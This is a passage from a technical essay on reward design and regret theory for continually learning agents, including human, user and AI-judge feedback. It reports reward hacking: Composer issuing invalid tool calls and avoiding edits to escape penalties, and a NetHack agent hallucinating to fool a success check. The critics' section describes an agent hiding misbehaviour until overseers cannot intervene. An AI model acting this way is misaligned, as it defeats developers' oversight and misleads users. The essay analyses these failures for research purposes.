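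Ordinarily $\sigma_k$ can only shrink as evidence accumulates, so the system would remain certain of an outdated opinion. PEARL represents each response and user by a vector of learned features $g$ and stores its uncertainty in a matrix $A^{-1}$, with $\sigma = \sqrt{g^\top A^{-1} g}$. If an error exceeds the user's running average, the system restores some uncertainty along the features of the response that caused it:

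$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(\text{error})^2\, g g^\top.$$

Suppose the uncertainty $\sigma$ has fallen to 0.1 in every direction, $\eta$ is 0.01 as in the experiments, and errors of 0.6 keep occurring for responses with the same unit-length feature vector. The uncertainty then rises towards 0.25 in the direction of that vector and stays at 0.1 in unrelated directions. If a user starts to prefer long answers to short ones but still wants accurate ones, the system need not relearn the preference for accuracy.

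Methods that discount all old evidence at the same rate did worse when half the users' preferences were reversed. A sliding window over the latest 200 to 1,000 interactions scored between 0.544 and 0.560, hardly better than random choice. Gradually reducing the weight of all old evidence scored 0.581 or 0.614, depending on the rate. These results are only weak evidence against Christiano and colleagues' buffer of recent labels, because there were about 1,500 users and even the longest window held less than one interaction per user on average.

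Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested a gradual change. They moved the ratings of 75% of users towards their reverse over the first three passes, then held them fixed. The greedy system was slightly ahead of PEARL after the third pass (0.603 against 0.595), but PEARL led after the tenth (0.641 against 0.605). PEARL without its special forgetting scored 0.639, so almost all the benefit came from exploration. The researchers did not test preferences that never stop changing, which they consider unrealistic because people's tastes settle after a transition. That may be true of one person, but a system that serves a changing population under changing rules may never have a stable period in which its exploration improves its results.

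### How far these results carry over

Other agents with a frozen model would probably fail in the same way, since the failure comes from outdated labels and doesn't depend on the details of the task. PEARL's advantage is less certain to carry over, because it built up over ten passes through the same interactions, and an agent learning from a single stream gets only one. After the first pass, PEARL scored 0.544 and the frozen model 0.541 when half the users had reversed. At the same point, the greedy system was ahead of PEARL when a quarter had reversed, and PEARL had a clear lead over the greedy system, of 0.047, only when three quarters had.

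The experiments also differ from the situation that motivates the method. The argument for selective forgetting is that people usually change some preferences and keep others, but the researchers reversed each affected user's ratings completely. They made every change themselves, whereas a deployed agent may alter what people want.

Selecting a response is simpler than controlling a machine. The choice does not affect which request comes next, so a mistake results in only one poor answer. When actions have lasting consequences, the agent may have to take many steps to reach the states that are now desirable, and trying an uncertain action along the way can cause damage. Feedback is also much more plentiful in response selection. PEARL gets a rating after every choice and can react to a single surprising rating. The Atari reward model got a comparison about every 7,350 steps, and because 5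 to 10% of the human labels were wrong, one surprising label is weak evidence that the goal has changed.

### Forgetting and the ability to learn

The remaining cause of drift is forgetting. A reward model that trains only on recent labels can forget older ones that are still valid. Cossu and colleagues describe a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones. Mixing old labels into each round of training protects against forgetting, and the designer can check whether this works by testing the model on a fixed set of old comparisons that are never used for training.

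Loss of plasticity is harder to recognise, because low accuracy on new labels could also mean that the task is difficult or the annotators inconsistent. If a new network fits the same labels better than the old one does, that is a sign the old one has lost plasticity. Neither the Atari experiments nor PEARL made this comparison. Ibarz and colleagues tracked how well their reward models fitted the labels during training. After each 100,000 steps of play, they trained on another 100,000 pairs, sampled from a store that never reached 7,000. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times its lowest possible value. They attribute this to tiny score differences between similar clips, which is plausible given how well the agent played. But without a new network for comparison, their curves cannot rule out a loss of plasticity.

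A designer who has kept the labels can train a new reward model from scratch at any time, while the old one continues to supply rewards. The agent has no equivalent remedy, because it cannot relive its past. The new model's rewards may have a different scale and zero point, but the designer can limit the difference by matching the average and spread of the two models' rewards on the same recent clips before switching.

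## Taking rewards from measured outcomes, users and AI judges

Human annotators are too slow to keep up with a system that acts millions of times a day. A designer can instead take the reward from instruments that measure what happened, from the way users respond, or from another AI model. These sources can produce many more rewards, but each misses things that a careful annotator might have noticed.

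### Judging an action by its consequences

In 2025, Silver and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human judgement limits both what an agent can learn and how fast it can learn. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice usually does so before anyone has followed it, which they call prejudgement. An agent trained on these ratings gets no credit for a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant might use the user's resting heart rate, a language tutor might use exam results, and an agent that searches for stronger materials might use tensile strength.

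People can supply grounded rewards too, by reporting an action's consequences rather than predicting them. For example, someone can eat a cake and report that it was tasty, instead of predicting from the recipe that it will be good. The comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected fall somewhere in between, because their annotators saw what the robot did, but only for a second or two, and had to guess what it would lead to.

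The argument is strongest for games. AlphaZero, which trained on wins and losses, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Experts scoring its moves by the standards of the time might well have discouraged some of those strategies. Outside games, consequences often take a long time to appear. A tutoring agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day values an exam 120 days away at about 30% of its full value, and it has to learn from that one result which of many lessons helped. Weekly tests would speed up learning, but the agent may then teach to the tests. The exam may also be a poor measure of whether the pupil can hold a conversation.

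Measured outcomes work well as rewards when the result arrives fairly soon, covers most of what people care about, and is measured by an instrument the agent cannot tamper with. Few tasks outside a laboratory or a simulation meet all three conditions.

### A reward that the user can adjust

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent with one fixed signal would be hard to direct towards whatever its user wants. They sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward that a neural network computes from measured signals and from the agent's exchanges with the user. At the upper level, the user's feedback, such as a satisfaction rating, adjusts the network. They give no formula, but one way to write the scheme is

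$$\max_\theta\; U(\pi_\theta), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\theta(x_t)\Big],$$

where $x_t$ stands for the signals and exchanges at step $t$, $\theta$ for the settings of the reward network, and $U$ for the user's satisfaction with the policy that results.

In their example, a user asks for help to "improve my fitness", and the network returns some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the user starts with a resting heart rate $h$ of 70, sleeps $s = 7$ hours a night and takes $k = 6{,}000$ steps a day, and the reward is

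$$r = w_h\,\frac{70 - h}{5} + w_s\,(s - 7) + w_k\,\frac{k - 6000}{2000}.$$

The table shows what three exercise plans would earn, with invented numbers.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep (hours) | Steps | Reward, all weights 1 | Reward, sleep weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-evening runs | 65 | 6 | 12,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Lunchtime walks | 67.5 | 7.5 | 9,000 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Lunchtime runs | 65 | 7.5 | 10,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

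The agent starts out knowing only the first two plans. With equal weights it recommends late-evening runs, and the tired user gives a poor rating, so the upper level raises the weight on sleep. Once that weight passes 1.33, lunchtime walks earn a higher reward and the agent recommends them instead. The scheme is attractive because a little human feedback directs a lot of learning from measurements, without anyone having to label individual recommendations.

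Now suppose the agent starts suggesting lunchtime runs, which hurt the user's knees. The runs score at least as well as the walks on every signal, so no choice of positive weights ranks the walks higher. If the user complains every week, the upper level will keep changing the weights without solving the problem. It could give lower heart rates or extra steps a negative weight, but that would defeat the purpose of the assistant. Adding the user's reports of pain to the inputs would solve the problem. Silver and Sutton's scheme allows this, but somebody has to realise that the inputs don't include pain.

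User feedback is also sparse. A tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 525,600 a year, while a user who gives a rating every week produces 52. Fifty-two ratings may be enough to set three weights but not a hundred, especially when a low rating may reflect a bad week at work.

The word "improve" is also hard to turn into a reward when the task has no end. If the reward is the daily change in some bounded measure of fitness, the changes telescope, as changes in a potential do, so their long-run average is zero whatever the agent recommends. If the reward counts gains and ignores losses, the agent earns most from a user who repeatedly gets fit and lapses, as Klassen's cyclist earned reward by riding back and forth. Rewarding the level of fitness every day avoids both problems.

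### Whether correction comes in time

Silver and Sutton expect this kind of feedback to repair bad rewards as well as tune good ones. In their version of the thought experiment about an agent that maximises the number of paper clips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward function before paper clip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people revise targets when somebody starts to game them. They say such correction is often possible, but concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also say that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

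Critics object that this is the ordinary way of debugging an agent, and that it stops working once the agent plans well enough. A researcher who sees a boat going round in circles can change its reward, because the boat's policy takes no account of the researcher. A more capable agent might predict that people will change its reward or switch it off if they dislike what it is doing. Correction would then be an obstacle to its current goal, and the best plan under the current reward might be to behave well until nobody could intervene. Even the fitness assistant could learn to ask for ratings only after rest days. Some harm is also irreversible, so changing the reward afterwards would be too late. And changing the reward helps only if the network can represent a safe one. If every combination of the available signals leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, the upper level has no safe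 reward to choose.

One reply is that an agent which never stops learning gets feedback on each new kind of behaviour as soon as it tries it, so the behaviour is outside its experience only once. This is an advantage over a frozen policy, but it doesn't help with actions that cannot be undone, or with situations the agent deliberately avoids and so never learns about. Another reply is that companies may be unable to build extremely capable agents without first solving reward hacking, in which case the solutions would exist by the time they were needed. But developers mostly fix the failures they see, and those fixes could work in every case they have tried and still fail in a more extreme one. A designer could also limit the reward to what happens in the next hour. This weakens the motive for long deceptive plans, but it also prevents the agent from pursuing goals that take months, which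 are the main reason Silver and Sutton give for wanting such agents.

Correction by trial and error is probably good enough for an assistant that can only recommend exercise. The objection applies to agents that can predict what their overseers will do and influence what those overseers see, and the two-level scheme has no step for detecting when an agent has gained these abilities. Silver and Sutton claim that correction will often work, which could be true even if it fails in the cases that matter most.

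### Accepted suggestions

Cursor Tab has so many users that it needs no separate raters. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how its reward works. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

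$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The agent therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A designer who prefers a different threshold $\tau$ can use rewards of $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection. The reward used in practice also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

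The usual way to avoid showing poor suggestions is to filter them out. According to Jain, GitHub Copilot did this in 2022 with a small model that scored each situation from 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted to train the Tab model not to produce poor suggestions. It used a policy-gradient algorithm, which needs data from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can begin the next one. Each round takes one and a half to two hours, during which Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests on average, although it does not show a suggestion for every request.

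The new model's 21% drop in suggestions and 28% rise in acceptance rate nearly cancel out. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before for the same number of requests. The gain was mostly in fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, then for every 100 suggestions the old model showed, rejections fell from 75 to about 54. This improvement is worthwhile, but smaller than the 28% might suggest.

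Acceptance measures whether a suggestion looked useful when it appeared, not whether the programmer kept the code or the program worked. It also gives no information about suggestions the model withheld. If a new version of a programming library makes a once unpopular suggestion useful, the agent can discover this only if it still makes that suggestion occasionally. A policy that has learned to stay silent in a situation always gets zero reward there, whether or not silence is still the right choice.

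User feedback is a good choice of reward when responses are quick and plentiful and a bad action does little harm. For example, a programmer can dismiss a poor suggestion in a fraction of a second. User feedback is a worse choice when users cannot judge the quality of what they received, as with medical advice or the security of a program.

### Gaps in what users reveal

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the team could release an updated version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, and the team tests the new version before users get it. They prefer real users to simulated ones because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

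Some of the measures used for Composer are closer to the true reward than acceptance is. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code than the previous version's, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message. But the agent still learned to exploit the reward in two ways.

The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads a file or runs a program. The training system discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. For example, if success earned 1 and failure earned −1, a task with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.6. A discarded example would contribute nothing, so an invalid call would be better. Cursor Tab learns when to stay silent through the same calculation, but nobody intended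 Composer to have this option. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. This is hard to recognise in any single conversation, because asking is often right. The team noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

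Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. Their experience with Composer is the best practical evidence for Silver and Sutton's claim that developers can correct rewards as they go, but it is limited. The team found the second exploit because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and an exploit that changed none of the monitored quantities could have lasted much longer. Composer was also avoiding bad scores, not concealing a plan from its developers. Finally, users usually respond to an edit within an hour, whereas Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours between responses. Feedback would then be rarer but better informed, because users would be judging a complete piece of work, and an exploit would have more time to do damage before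 anyone saw the result.

### What a ride is worth

Lyft's agent has to consider the future, because every match changes where its drivers are. Its reward is money, although Behdin and colleagues give completed rides as an example of the feedback that ride-hailing companies observe. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain that the system treats each driver as an agent that earns the fare for a trip and nothing while idle. It keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the next several hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am and go on to earn \$300 and \$150, the estimate for that place and time is \$225.

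The value of offering a driver a particular trip is

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\left[\gamma^d\,V(s') - V(s)\right],$$

where $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the probability of cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip and $s'$ the destination. Suppose a driver is in a place worth \$100 in future earnings. A \$25 trip to a suburb worth \$80 has a value of \$5 if we ignore discounting and cancellations. A \$15 trip to a city centre worth \$110 has a value of \$25, so the cheaper trip is better. Every few seconds, the system collects the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total value. It then updates its estimates from the results. In Miami, the estimates rose on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and came back to normal within days.

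Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off for everyone in a region. Giving it to only half of the users would not have worked, because better-placed drivers would have served the other half as well. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft's estimate of the extra revenue comes from its own internal models.

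The reward includes drivers' earnings but not ratings or cancellations, so better ratings and fewer cancellations are stronger evidence of real improvement than higher earnings would have been. An agent can raise its reward by exploiting flaws in how it is defined, but has no direct incentive to improve measures outside the reward. This is a good reason to leave some measures out.

A reward based on earnings doesn't measure how rides are distributed among passengers. A trip to a quiet neighbourhood has a lower value because the driver will earn less after it, so when drivers are scarce, people who live there may be more likely to go without. Service could get worse in some places even with a 13% improvement on average. The reward also omits people who have given up on Lyft, since the agent observes only actual requests.

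The experiment has a similar limitation because periods with and without the new system alternated within the same city and involved the same people. If a policy slowly drove away riders or drivers over several months, results would worsen equally in both kinds of period, and the comparison would show no difference. Such slow changes, caused by the agent itself, are a central worry about agents that learn from one long stream of experience.

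Lyft's designers also kept the agent simple. They built $V(s)$ as a weighted sum of factors such as zone, time of day and vehicle type, because a deep network would not have been transparent enough for such a critical system. Such an agent can still exploit a bad reward, but it cannot plan to hide this from its owners. We can therefore learn little from its success about the more capable agents in the dispute over Silver and Sutton's proposal.

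### A language model as annotator

Many tasks have no convenient outcome to measure and no large group of users, but a designer can ask a language model to do the annotator's job. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tested this on NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. Between 10% and 20% of the game's screens include a short message, such as a report that a door has opened or a monster has died. The researchers recorded many games played by an existing agent at different stages of its training. They showed pairs of messages from these games to the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) and asked it to choose the better message or neither.

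The rest of the procedure is close to the one for human comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the language model's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, with one message in place of each clip. Klissarov and colleagues then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it. They made two adjustments: the agent received no reward for messages that scored below a threshold $\epsilon$, and the reward for a message shrank each time it appeared again in the same game:

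$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{\hat r(m)}{N(m)^\beta} \quad \text{if } \hat r(m) \ge \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of times that message $m$ has appeared in the current game, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward shrinks.

An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on the sum of the two did better still. This seems to be partly because the score encourages reckless play. The agent trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the agent trained on the language model's preferences killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. On two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, an agent trained on that reward alone never succeeded, while the agents that used Motif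 made substantial progress.

The language model tended to prefer messages that promise later progress, such as one about a door opening. Klissarov and colleagues consider this a strength because the agent is rewarded for the first step towards a discovery and doesn't have to learn that step's importance from a distant result. Marklund and colleagues would say that opening doors is a means that could become an end, and an agent might open and close one door forever. Dividing the reward by $N(m)^\beta$ protects against this. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for the first door opening, 100 door openings earn a total of about 5.2.

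That protection depends on the count resetting with each new game. In a task with no restarts, the thousandth door would earn 0.001, and the reward for every common event would shrink toward zero even if the event was still useful. A designer could count only recent appearances, but the agent could then wait for the count to fall and collect the same reward again. Motif's results therefore do not carry over directly to a continuing task, even if the language model's judgement is just as good there.

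### Hallucinating the goal

The hardest task in the study gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on both this reward and Motif's succeeded in about 30% of games, although no earlier agent had made real progress without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched the games, they found that the agent almost never left the first level.

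Instead, it waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures from the game. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking, and if it survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The program that checked for success looked for a nearby character that appeared to be the oracle, so it gave the reward.

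The direct cause of this failure was a flaw in the hand-written check, which was supposed to measure an outcome, and not the language model's preferences. But an agent that trained only on the check never found the exploit, probably because it could not survive long enough. Motif's reward taught agents the necessary skills. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour together. Any scheme that combines several signals, including Silver and Sutton's, could have the same problem, so testing each signal separately is not enough. In this case the check was easy to repair. When the researchers counted success only if the character was not hallucinating, agents still found the oracle, though less often.

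The exploit also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Klissarov and colleagues rephrased their prompt to the language model without changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The two prompts led to similar game scores, so a designer who compared them only by score would have missed this difference in behaviour.

Using a prompted AI judge makes it easier to change the goal. A designer can resubmit all the stored pairs under new instructions and train a new reward model on the answers, instead of waiting for new labels to outnumber the old ones. Adding an instruction to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold, and asking for combat led to 150% more kills. However, any rewording of the prompt, or a new version of the language model, may change the reward in unintended ways. Keeping the old judge and comparing its answers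 with the new one's would at least show which judgments had changed.

### Judges that watch, and tasks that machines set

Motif's language model received only one-line messages, not images of the screen. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays many different three-dimensional games from the screen image alone, using a keyboard and mouse. Most of its training data came from human players. Open-world games often have no score that measures whether an agent has followed an arbitrary instruction, so to improve without more human data, the agent needs another way to choose tasks and judge success. The SIMA Team used Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for both. One model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and a reward model scores recordings of the attempts. The team reports that the agent learned new skills this way in games that were new to it,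 and that it also improved in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model.

This removes the last regular human contribution, so the judge's mistakes matter more. In *SIMA 2*, the agent and the judge are both versions of Gemini. If Gemini tends to mistake one object in an unfamiliar game for another, the agent may fetch the wrong object and the judge may approve. Human annotators also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the agent.

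Some arithmetic shows which mistakes to worry about. Suppose a judge approves 95% of real successes and 5% of failures, and the agent has just started on a hard task that it completes 2% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the judge approves 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so 72% of the rewards go to failures. That looks disastrous, but it mostly makes learning slower. If the errors are random and the agent succeeds with probability $q$, its expected reward is

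$$0.95\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.90\,q,$$

which still increases with real success.

Errors that follow a pattern are much worse than random ones. Suppose an agent is supposed to build a wall, and it finds that standing in front of a half-built one gets the judge's approval 60% of the time. If it can build a proper wall in 30% of attempts, trying to do so gets an average reward of 0.32, compared with 0.60 for the trick. The judge could be very accurate on ordinary recordings and still train the agent to use the trick, because those recordings rarely contain it. As with a learned reward model, people therefore have to check verdicts on the agent's current behavior, especially approvals.

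Replacing the judge with a program reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, then rewarded the model for rewriting the feature so that the program's existing tests passed. A test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, and a plausible explanation can't change that result. But Cursor reports that generating such tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. As an agent gets better at programming, it also gets better at finding ways to pass tests without completing the task.

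An AI judge is most useful when people can describe what they want but no instrument can measure it, and when a wrong verdict does little harm, as in a game. For an agent that runs machinery or handles money, a designer could still use a judge to select moments in the agent's experience for people to review, but base the reward itself on slower, more reliable evidence.

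## What the mathematical guarantees assume

Theorists can tell a designer in advance how much true reward an agent will lose while it learns from comparisons, if the problem is small and simple. Most of their proofs assume that the agent can restart repeatedly, and only some of these have counterparts for an agent that cannot.

### A regret bound for comparisons

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, were among the first to prove a bound on regret for an agent that sees only comparisons between trajectories. Their agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each in an environment with finitely many states. In every episode it chooses two policies, runs each of them once, and learns which of the two trajectories the annotator prefers. A known function $\phi$ describes each trajectory $\tau$ by $d$ numbers, its features. For a delivery van, these might be the time taken, the fuel burned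 and the number of hard stops. The true score is a weighted sum of the features,

$$s(\tau) = \langle \phi(\tau), w^* \rangle,$$

and the agent does not know the weights $w^*$. The annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the two scores. A feature may describe the trajectory as a whole, so the score need not be a sum of rewards for single steps.

In each episode, the algorithm fits the weights to all the comparisons so far and estimates how uncertain they are. It discards every policy that some other policy beats by more than this uncertainty. From the remaining policies, it picks the two whose expected features differ most in the directions where the weights are least certain. For example, if the weight on fuel is still unclear, the agent will compare a policy that uses little fuel with one that uses a lot, as long as both remain candidates for the best policy.

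Regret is the shortfall of the two policies' average score from that of the best policy $\pi^*$, added up over all episodes:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ s(\pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)\big) \right].$$

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithms, this is at most of the order of

$$\kappa d \sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,dT} + H^{3/2}|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,dT},$$

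where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of learning what the annotator wants, and the other two are the cost of learning how the environment works.

Every term grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so the regret is sublinear, meaning the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If the total were $10\sqrt{T}$, the average would be 1 after 100 episodes and 0.1 after 10,000. Halving the average takes four times as many episodes. The total keeps growing, and a terrible episode can still happen at any time, provided such episodes become rarer.

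The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little an annotator's answer reveals when one trajectory is much better than the other. It is the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(x)} = e^x + 2 + e^{-x}$$

over the possible differences $x$ in score, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. If scores differ by at most 3, $\kappa$ is about 22. If they can differ by 10, it is about 22,000, because an annotator picks the better trajectory almost every time whether the gap is 9 or 10. When each step can add up to 0.1 to the difference, lengthening the episodes from 30 steps to 100 has exactly this effect.

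Even with the smaller value, $\kappa = 22$, the bound is very loose. With ten features, the first term alone keeps the bound on average regret above 0.3, a tenth of the largest possible difference, until about 540,000 comparisons. That is roughly 80 times as many as Ibarz and colleagues used for an Atari game. Algorithms often do better than their bounds, but this one would also be very hard to run because it has to search through whole policies. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes preference-based algorithms for finite problems as computationally intractable even when there are few states.

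The proof depends on six assumptions.

- Same start: every episode begins in a state from one known distribution.
- Fixed horizon: every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps.
- Fixed reward: neither the weights $w^*$ nor the environment's transition probabilities ever change.
- Known features: the designer knows $\phi$, and the true score is exactly linear in it.
- Correct annotator model: the annotator's errors follow the logistic formula.
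- Free exploration: the agent may run any policy that could still be the best, whatever damage it does.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, match the bound up to constants for a method that corrects a hand-written reward. Their result assumes the same setting, and they call such assumptions restrictive. The shaping theorem requires much weaker assumptions, because its algebra works on any single trajectory.

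### Without a fresh start

Suppose an agent that drives a delivery van compares a fast policy with a gentle one. In a simulator, both runs begin at the depot with a full tank. On the road, the gentle run begins wherever the fast one stopped, perhaps across town with an empty tank, and loses the comparison because of that starting point. The one bit of feedback then reflects both the policy and its starting situation, and the proof includes no method for separating their effects.

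A partial substitute exists for agents with numerical rewards. In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, Nguyen and Cheng (2023) keep the episodes of $H$ steps but start each one where the last ended. Somebody resets the agent only when it needs rescue, such as when a walking robot has fallen over. They prove that the regret and the number of resets both grow no faster than about $\sqrt{d^3H^4T}$, where $d$ is the number of features in their model of the environment and $T$ is the number of episodes. Resets therefore become rarer but may never stop. With $d = 10$ and $H = 10$, and ignoring constants, the bound falls below one reset per episode only after ten million episodes, which is more than three years at one step per second.

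Nguyen and Cheng also assume that some policy can avoid a reset in every episode, wherever the episode starts. They show that if this is guaranteed only for the first episode, then for any learning algorithm there is an environment in which the agent keeps needing resets at a constant rate. They report that for a learner in one endless episode, sublinear regret usually requires either that there be no inescapable states or that the agent know where they are. Neither condition is assured for an agent that learns continually in a factory.

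### Comparing moments instead of episodes

Pacchiano and colleagues left infinite horizons to future work. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, remove the episode altogether by comparing single moments. They give every pair of moments a preference margin $M$, which is positive if people prefer the first state and action to the second. If $x^\pi$ is the visitation distribution of policy $\pi$ in the long run, then $\pi$ is optimal when

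$$\sum_{s,a}\sum_{s',a'} x^{\pi}(s,a)\,x^{\pi'}(s',a')\,M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big) \ge 0$$

for every other policy $\pi'$. In other words, a random moment from the life of $\pi$ is on average at least as good as a random moment from the life of any rival.

This definition works even if preferences run in a circle, which no numerical reward can represent. Suppose a robot has three gaits, and people prefer one gait to another if it is better on at least two of position, speed and stability. They may then prefer gait A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the margins are equal and the robot can switch freely, the optimal policy uses each gait a third of the time. A group's votes can form such a circle even when every member's preferences are consistent, so the case matters for any agent that serves many people.

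Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that the agent loses nothing by acting on the current state alone. They also show that a linear program of manageable size can find the optimal policy. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program has 11,001 variables, whereas the standard method for such games would have to consider $10^{1000}$ policies. For larger problems, they give an iterative algorithm whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ iterations. Each iteration is a round of computation rather than a step of experience, so the result does not bound what an agent loses while it learns from ongoing experience.

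The results also need the environment to be "unichain", meaning that under any fixed deterministic policy, the agent must end up in the same set of recurring states wherever it began. As with average reward in general, this excludes a machine that can run forever under one policy but be wrecked under another. Annotators comparing isolated moments may also favour promising positions, which is why Marklund and colleagues' agent stopped short of its goal.

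### When preferences change

The best-developed theory of changing preferences concerns dueling bandits, problems in which the learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and faces the same options next time whatever it picked. *ANACONDA* (2022) explains why the usual measure, regret against a single fixed option, fails when preferences change. Suppose option 1 is best for the first half of the rounds and option 2 for the second half. A learner that always picks option 1 has almost no regret by this measure, because no single option does well throughout, yet it is wrong half the time. Dynamic regret counts these mistakes because it compares the learner in each round with the best option in that round.

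*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proves that with $k$ options and $L$ changes of preference, dynamic regret over $T$ rounds can be as low as about $\sqrt{LkT}$. With four options and one change in 10,000 rounds, that is 200, or 0.02 per round. But if preferences keep changing every 100 rounds, $L$ is $T/100$ and the bound becomes $0.2\,T$, or 0.2 per round however long the learner runs. Dynamic regret can grow more slowly than $T$ only if changes become rarer, which an agent in a changing market has no reason to expect.

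A constant loss may still be the best available, and it is better than a frozen system's loss. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences can switch even once at an unknown time, a policy that never uses feedback on its own actions makes mistakes in proportion to the number of rounds. A policy that corrects itself after its first mistake following each switch makes about as many mistakes as there are switches. The proof assumes that a single piece of feedback identifies the right action, which a comparison generally does not.

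Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, add states to the bandit problem. Their example is a recommendation page that shows a user two items, and the pair shown affects what the user looks at next. Preferences may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. They score each option by its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, so that options can be ranked even when preferences are circular. The best achievable regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$, so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

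Their guarantee still assumes a fixed start and a fixed horizon, and it compares the learner with the best single policy for the whole run. It also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first episode, so the recommendation page can affect what the user sees next but not what the user likes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case that worried Behdin and colleagues, in which a system's suggestions gradually change its users' tastes.

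### Imperfect features, annotators and exploration

The linear score fails if people care about something the features omit, as when the fitness assistant's signals did not include knee pain. The agent may then settle on the wrong policy and lose a constant amount in every episode. Theorists have relaxed the linearity assumption. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, allows any family of return functions with a finite "eluder dimension", roughly a limit on how many times new evidence can be surprising before the function is settled. But the designer still chooses the family in advance, and an agent much smaller than its world will keep meeting things that no member of the family describes.

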